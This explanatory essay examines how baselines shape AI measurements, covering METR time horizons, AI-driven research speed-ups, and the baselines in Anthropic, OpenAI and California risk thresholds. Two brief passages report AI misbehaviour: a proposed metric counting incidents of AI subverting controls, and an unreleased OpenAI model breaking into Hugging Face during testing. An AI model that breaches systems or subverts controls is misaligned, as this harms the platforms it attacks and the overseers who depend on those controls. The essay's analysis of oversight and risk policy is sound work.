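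Tools affect results as much as skill does. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's account of the study, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%, so the ratio of the system's accuracy to the physicians' fell from 2.3 to 1.7.

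In an earlier Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians averaged about 20% on the journal's cases without search engines, reference works or AI. The physicians and cases may differ between the two studies, so the 16-point gap doesn't reliably measure how much reference works help. But the same system could have been reported as four times as accurate as doctors under the earlier paper's rules and 2.3 times as accurate under the other study's.

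Neither set of rules matches conditions in a hospital where a generalist can ask a specialist or consult an AI model. The 36% figure is a good baseline for tracking diagnostic AI over ten years, because physicians with textbooks will probably do about as well in 2036. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want to know how its own physicians do with the tools they already have, including any AI.

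For the same reason, the reference group for a fixed yardstick has to work without AI. Suppose a task takes a professional eight hours unaided and two hours with a current AI model. If testers timed the task again with AI allowed, it would become a two-hour task. If every task shrank in the same proportion, a model's time horizon would drop from eight hours to two even though the model had not got any worse.

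Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure the differences between people and AI reliably. They ask researchers to design and run these comparisons more carefully and to report how they did it. Without such reporting, readers can't tell whether a "superhuman" model beat specialists with their usual tools or a few hurried volunteers.

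### When the tests run out

The most practical objection to fixed yardsticks is that they saturate. Once a model passes nearly every task in a set, the set can't measure whether the model's ability exceeds those tasks by a little or a lot.

Time-horizon estimates quickly become imprecise once a model passes most of the longest tasks. Suppose those tasks take people 16 hours and s in the formula is 1. A model that passes 80% of them has odds of 4, which implies a horizon of 64 hours. If it passes 85%, the implied horizon is 91 hours. With 20 such tasks, the difference between those scores is one task. Both horizons are also far longer than any task METR would have timed, so the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

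In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older models, because they fail enough tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

METR has added harder tasks more than once, but new tasks can shift the old results. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, which cut the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the GPT-4 version with the 57% cut grew 3.6-fold, although neither model had changed. The long-run doubling time barely moved, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. A forecaster can therefore trust the trend more than the gap between any two models.

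Longer tasks also take a lot of work to time. Having three people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the longest new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the originals. The yardstick becomes less reliable as more of its task times are estimates, and the best models have now reached week-long tasks.

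### What one unit of progress means

People also disagree about whether these scales have a meaningful unit. An hour seems meaningful because employers pay for labour by the hour. But if hours measure capability directly, a model that goes from 20 hours to 40 has improved as much as all earlier models combined, and the same will be true of the next doubling. Few people who use each new model would describe the improvement that way.

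Taking logarithms makes every doubling count equally, which seems more sensible but isn't obviously right either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI. The relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, it was close to the straight line that METR assumes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

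A sharp rise in horizons might reflect models crossing the flat stretch rather than an acceleration in progress. Fithian's adjusted horizons also predicted results better than the standard ones, and Fithian recommends publishing them with plots that show where the relationship bends.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because the size of its steps depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. The best index score has risen in roughly a straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially, but the two trends are compatible. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. Whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore depends on the scale, which has to be chosen for a particular purpose.

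Some conclusions don't depend on the unit, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it or the date on which each level was first reached. Raschka's estimate that the best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the best proprietary ones depends only on order and dates, as does a finding that one lab caught up with another within a week.

How models rank can depend on which benchmarks go into the index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. An index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Fable 5.1 first. The choice of benchmarks also affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where labs can train models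 intensively because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

### Old tasks and current work

A fixed set of AI tasks can become outdated, just as a basket of goods from 1990 is a poor guide to what people buy now. It can also be unrepresentative from the start. METR's original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

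People often overlook these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely sharing the chart, often suggesting that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. But METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest numerical case that the gap is large. Naam used index scores to extrapolate METR's chart and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. This was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which published data on its staff's use of AI in *Research acceleration* (2026). That ratio implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. When Naam compared the same models in both settings, the ratio was still 33.

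Much of this gap comes from choosing the 80% horizon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same OpenAI data that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so the internal 50% horizon is probably not far below that range. A work week on METR's tasks is something like ten to twenty times longer, although the two figures may not describe the same model. That is still a big difference, but it changes a forecast far less than a factor of 133 does. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 15 is about 14 months of progress and a factor of 133 is more than two years.

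The internal success rate falls only from 80% to 46% while tasks become ten or twenty times longer. This suggests that many failures have little to do with length. Some requests may be vague or depend on facts the agent doesn't have, and others may be impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. If one request in four is impossible as written, no model can reach 80% at any length, so the 80% horizon will stay near zero. A human reference would help, since nobody knows how often a capable new employee would complete the same requests without asking for help.

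METR has responded by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models are better at evaluation design. METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But these are verbal grades, which are harder to extrapolate than hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

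Replacing all the old tasks would make the yardstick more relevant to current work but break the comparison with earlier models. Keeping a core of old tasks while adding new ones preserves the comparison, though with some drift. METR published two sets of results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which let forecasters see how much drift to expect.

### What a fixed yardstick can say about adoption

If a job requires a certain level of ability, a trend on a fixed scale can be used to estimate roughly when models will reach it. Comparisons with the previous model can't do this unless someone adds them up. A fixed yardstick is also useful when individual releases seem disappointing, because several small improvements can together make a model capable of a job that no earlier model could do.

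A tool can reach the required level without anyone switching to it. The adoption inequality depends on the difference in value between the new tool and the one in use, and a fixed yardstick measures only the new tool. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 156.3. That is a gain of 6.3 points for someone moving from GPT-5, but less than one point for someone using Claude Opus 4.6, which is well within the margin of error. The score doesn't include prices, checking time or switching costs. A high score also doesn't guarantee usable work, as Hong found with the two models at the top of the index.

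Adoption also depends on how reliable a tool has to be, and the headline horizon uses a 50% success rate, which few businesses would accept. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and s at 1 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. If s is 0.6, meaning success falls more gradually with task length, the limit is about one minute. A modest change in the curve's slope can therefore determine whether a tool can be left alone with short assignments or needs checking almost every time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

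## How much AI speeds up AI research, and compared with what

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so progress on a fixed yardstick may itself get faster as the models improve. Forecasters express the size of this effect as a speed-up factor:

speed-up = pace of research with the AI tools / pace of research with the baseline tools

Suppose AI makes a lab's research 1.5 times as fast this year as it would be without AI, and will make it 3 times as fast next year. Next year's speed-up is 3 compared with no AI but 2 compared with this year's tools, because 3 / 1.5 = 2. Someone told only that AI will triple research speed might expect the lab to get three times as much done next year as this year, which would be 50% too high.

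Confusion about the baseline can also lead people to underestimate AI's contribution. One website displayed estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, measured against the AI of 2022–23. A reader complained that they had mistaken these for speed-ups over no AI and expected most people to do the same, although another participant doubted that many were seriously misled. If the 2023 tools already made research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, a further speed-up of 1.5 times over those tools makes it 1.65 times as fast. The gap between the two measures would probably be much wider with a 2025 baseline.

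### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

It isn't obvious what "four times" means here. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four things that people call productivity uplift:

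| Measure | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work, such as lines of code, comes from AI? |

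Current work acceleration can be far higher than the others, because people take on work that takes little effort with AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful but presumably not worth four years of an engineer's salary, so counting them as four years of output exaggerates what the company gained.

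Redwood Research guesses that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was only about 1.55, with low confidence. Even a true factor of 4 would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments, the post's rough model is

pace of AI research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

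pace of AI progress = 2/3 × pace of AI research + 1/3

The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't change. With L at 4 and C at 1, research is about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. With L at 1.55, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

Doubling overall progress takes an L of about 5.3 in this model, but that number depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The required L is about 21 at 0.3 and about 3.7 at 0.7. The post estimates that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that would need about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the observed figure was 4. Redwood Research thinks an L of 40 would do much more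 than double progress, and its formula gives a factor of about 5.4. People who agree on how productive the staff are can therefore disagree about whether a doubling is close.

### From 9-fold to 81-fold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these amount to a 9-fold "effective scale-up". A second year at the same pace would multiply the total by 9 again, so twice the rate means 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. An 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, because the gains multiply:

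relative rate of progress = log(effective scale-up) / log(9)

Suppose computing power still grows 3-fold a year and AI speeds up only the work on algorithms. Doubling the pace of overall progress, to 81-fold a year, then requires a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, which is three years of progress at the old pace.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. If the labour exponent is 0.55 and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers who work twice as fast make algorithmic progress about 1.46 times as fast. Algorithms then improve about 5-fold in a year, the effective scale-up is 15-fold, and the overall rate is 1.23 times the baseline.

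Human bottlenecks reduce the gain further. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of the code. If review originally takes a quarter of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most four times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

### Trials with programmers

A randomized trial can measure how people work without AI, which survey respondents can only imagine. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from large projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a speed-up factor of about 0.84. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%.

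Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The mistaken self-assessments are still relevant because companies still rely on staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that a staff survey there provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the survey's framing, and its own earlier finding that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

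By early 2026, some developers were declining to join METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software development because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Some participants also held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. METR thought this probably made its new estimates of the speed-up too low (METR, 2026).

Suppose ten developers each have a job that takes six hours without AI. With AI, five of them need two hours and the other five need five, so the total falls from 60 hours to 35, a speed-up of 1.7. If four of the five who gain most refuse to join the trial, the remaining six need 36 hours without AI and 27 with it, and the measured speed-up is 1.3. The same bias arises when developers join but hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most. The bias gets worse as the tools improve, because more people then have a strong reason to stay away.

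There may also be an opposite bias that inflates the speed-up. Developers who have spent a year directing AI agents could be out of practice at writing code by hand, which would slow the no-AI group. A trial run today can measure how much slower these developers work when AI is taken away, which may differ from how much slower they would be if AI had never arrived.

### Counting code and AI-led work

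Companies also publish figures from their own records, with varying baselines. An Anthropic article reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The multiple can't be exactly 8 for both baselines, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025. For example, if the 2025 level was twice the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and output that was 8 times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the average.

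Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The figure also conflicts with a strict reading of Amdahl's law. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's post about the figure, one reader considered a case where engineers originally spent half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instantaneous coding can only double the output. An 8-fold rise therefore suggests that engineers are using code differently. For instance, they may be building and testing many more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

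In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. A share like this doesn't measure how much AI sped up the work, because it doesn't account for how long the work would have taken without AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely on its own). In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than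 90%. None of the work reached AL5.

The rise in six months is striking, but converting 26% into a speed-up requires several guesses. If the 26% were a share of staff time, and AI-led work needed no human time, staff could do the same work 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Supervising the AI would lower that figure, and the help AI gives on the rest of the work would raise it. The 26% also relies on one Claude model's judgment of how much another contributed, which may not be fair.

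Some of Anthropic's other tests compare models with people, and the results depend on which human decisions the testers choose. In one test, Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers.

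Another test has a cleaner baseline because every model starts from the same code, a small training program that it must make run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These speed-ups apply to the test program and don't show how much faster Anthropic trains its real models. Anthropic warns that they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using them only to compare models with one another and with people.

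### What else companies could track

Because no single number captures the effect of AI on research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies and outside groups track many at once. Their metrics include:

- results on evaluations of AI research skills, and randomized trials comparing humans with AI;
- staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions;
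- the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital;
- AI systems' permissions, incidents in which AI subverts controls, and later checks on how well human oversight worked.

Only the randomized trials and some surveys are likely to include a no-AI baseline. Most of the other metrics are useful mainly for comparison with the same company's earlier figures. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. It is more worrying, for example, if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in AI-generated work both rise than if only one does.

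They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. Suppose AI makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. Both are faster than they would be without AI, but each advance in capability now comes with half as much safety research as before. A company-wide speed-up factor would not show this difference, and Chan and colleagues think safety research may well be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

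### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have capability thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, and a model reaches the "High" one if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' "2024 baseline". This baseline is fixed but includes some AI, because OpenAI's researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024. Giving each researcher an assistant roughly doubles the staff. This is what Redwood Research calls parallel labour acceleration, which it considers much less useful than making the same people twice as fast.

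A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be model improvements as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. Models at the "High" level require strong security controls. If a model reaches Critical, the policy calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

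In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this replaced two earlier thresholds, including a lower one for a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Crossing the threshold now commits the company to measures such as ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development.

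The version of July 2026 changes the baseline. Under Anthropic's new wording, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them, where "extended" means over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. (A model would cross the threshold by another route if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.)

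The same pace of progress can look like a larger or smaller speedup depending on which of these baselines is used. In an invented example, capability on some index is rising by 18 points a year. It rose by an average of 8 points a year over 2018–2024 and by 10 points in 2024, which was also the fastest sustained pace reached without much help from AI.

| Test | Baseline pace | Multiple required | Pace required | Met at 18 points a year? |
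| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 8 | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 10 | 2 | 20 | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | 10 | 5 | 50 | No |

Anthropic revised its test partly to settle a case in which the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, because the easy improvements had run out, and AI has kept it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI, leaving progress at the same rate. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace. Anthropic's choice seems reasonable for a warning about acceleration, although a company in this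 position would already depend on AI for half its progress.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

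The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

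*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the finding as a doubling compared with "a year ago". METR's baseline is the average over about 19 months, so if progress was already speeding up towards the end of that period, the increase over a year ago is smaller.

The figure also differs from the speed-up over having no AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Without the extra AI help, the pace would be 1.2, so that help multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. But staff already had some AI help during the baseline period. If that earlier help made progress 1.2 times as fast, the total speed-up over no AI would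 be 1.67 × 1.2, or about 2.

On a strict reading, Anthropic's test requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would now expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice its best past rate. A factor of 2 would just qualify, but 1.67 would not. The difference between the two factors depends on how much AI was helping in 2024 and 2025, which nobody measured well.

Assessments differ on whether Anthropic has crossed the early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)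 agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and gives a personal opinion. Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The index has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the decision rests largely on judgement. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

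For a forecast, it matters more whether the speed-up will keep growing. At a constant factor of 2, progress that used to take four years takes two. If better models keep raising the factor, the same progress takes even less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But as Lorica points out, much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so Epoch AI's caution about work that is harder to check applies here too.

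## Danger measured against a world without advanced AI

OpenAI measures AI's help with its own research against a 2024 baseline, but it measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021. A comparison that old is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot. The argument for using it in safety policy is that an attacker's power to do harm depends on every tool within reach. An attack does the same harm whether the attacker's chatbot was the only one that could have helped or one of five. The other four are also part of the change that a policy on AI risk is meant to judge, so testers who include them in the baseline underestimate the danger.

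### Two companies with equal models

Suppose 10 in 100 people can complete a harmful task without AI. Companies A and B then release equally capable models, and 26 in 100 succeed with A's model, B's model or both.

Neither A's model nor B's adds anything to a world that already has the other. Each company can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together have enabled 16 more people to succeed. If both companies act on these reports, neither adds safeguards. If both instead use a world with neither model as their baseline, each finds an uplift of 16 and adds safeguards, and the number of successes falls back towards 10.

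This works only if both companies act. If B does nothing, A's safeguards prevent no attacks, which is why some policies let a company take its competitors into account. The pre-AI figures are also a poor way to divide blame, because they add up to 32 extra successes, 16 for each company, when only 16 occurred. But a threshold only has to show when a level of ability calls for protection, and an uplift of 16 does that for both companies.

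Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that what matters for society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and gives this as a reason for no longer promising to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still agree that somebody should measure the combined effect of all developers' models.

Subtracting the successes expected with 2021 tools separates the danger that AI has added from the danger that governments already faced and had presumably made some plans for. The people who would have succeeded with 2021 tools do just as much damage as the others, but subtracting them doesn't hide any growth in the total, because their number is constant. If a better model raises the number of successes from 26 to 30, the uplift over 2021 also rises by 4, from 16 to 20.

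### "Net new" and the tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses this kind of baseline twice, first to decide which kinds of risk to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't cause it at the same scale and cost "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. A novice's ability to make a biological weapon would be new, even though several governments built such weapons long before modern AI.

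Almost any outcome counts as new if described narrowly enough. A fraud that cost $10,000 to run in 2021 and costs $100 today is new at that price. OpenAI's other four criteria exclude most such cases, because the harm must also be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

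OpenAI also uses 2021 as the baseline for its biological and chemical threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here means help they would not have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to strong safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model.

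"Unlimited access" sets the baseline fairly high, since it presumably includes paid software and paywalled journals. The baseline year also allows for some language models, because GPT-3 came out in 2020, but ChatGPT was still about a year away.

### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic gives a dated baseline for only one of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people make known kinds of weapons, and Anthropic states no baseline for this comparison. The higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of what "otherwise" means, which is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

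Without the footnote, once any available model could replace the specialists, no later model could cross the threshold, however capable it was, because a team would no longer "otherwise" need to recruit a specialist. With the baseline held at 2023, the second model to reach that level crosses the threshold too.

### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has no baseline year. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments.

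The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information in a model's output if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

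Because of those last words, a developer can exclude information only if it is available from a book, a website or some other source that isn't a foundation model. Without them, a developer could also exclude anything already available from a rival's chatbot. The law defines a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised tool trained only on protein data might fall outside this definition, in which case a developer could perhaps cite it as another source.

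California's baseline therefore moves with time but excludes general-purpose AI. If a scientist publishes a method in 2026, the method becomes part of California's baseline, while under OpenAI's wording a model that explains it still offers something that 2021 tools could not. The definitions don't settle whether a chatbot's answer posted on a website also becomes part of California's baseline, though the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

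The exclusion also covers only information. A model that works out from a photograph why an experiment failed provides help that probably no public page offers in similar form.

The table applies the three baselines to one task, with invented numbers. With the new model, 26 people in 100 succeed.

| Baseline | Where it appears | Successes in 100 without the new model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
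| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI's "High" threshold | 10 | 16 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | 12 | 14 |
| Today's public sources, without foundation models | California's exclusion | 13 | 13 |

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the 2021 wording in the middle of its three tiers for these weapons. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a date. Search engines now include AI summaries, so a model could fit both tiers if it were far better than the tools of 2021 but only slightly better than a search today.

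The 2021 date may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* on August 18. OpenAI said that most of the framework dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. Two events led to the decision, and neither involved biology. OpenAI found that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

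OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December. On September 1 it was still assessing Astra against the old cyber threshold, and on October 30 its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still grouped its tests under the same three categories of risk, including biological and chemical. The 2021 baseline is therefore probably still in force, but there is no public confirmation of whether the new version will keep it.

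Changing only the baseline year would make the threshold much harder to reach. In the earlier example of four models released one after another, 10 people in 100 succeeded with 2021 tools, 22 with the third model and 26 with the fourth. If OpenAI moved the baseline to the year of the third model, the fourth model's uplift would fall from 16 people in 100 to 4, although the model would be no less dangerous. A company that updates its baseline also needs to adjust the required uplift.

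### How an uplift trial works

A threshold with a pre-AI baseline is usable only if someone knows how well people do without AI. An uplift trial measures this roughly as a drug trial measures a drug's effect.

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker described in the threshold, such as novices, and randomly assign each to one of two groups. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of motivation. The control group gets the baseline tools, usually the internet with AI blocked, and the other group gets the same tools plus the AI. Both groups have the same time, equipment and tasks. The tasks are either harmless substitutes for the dangerous work or questions to answer in writing.

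Graders score the results against criteria set in advance, without knowing which group produced each one. Researchers then compare the groups' success rates, often as a ratio with an interval showing how far chance could have shifted it.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They answered written questions, and experts graded the answers. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

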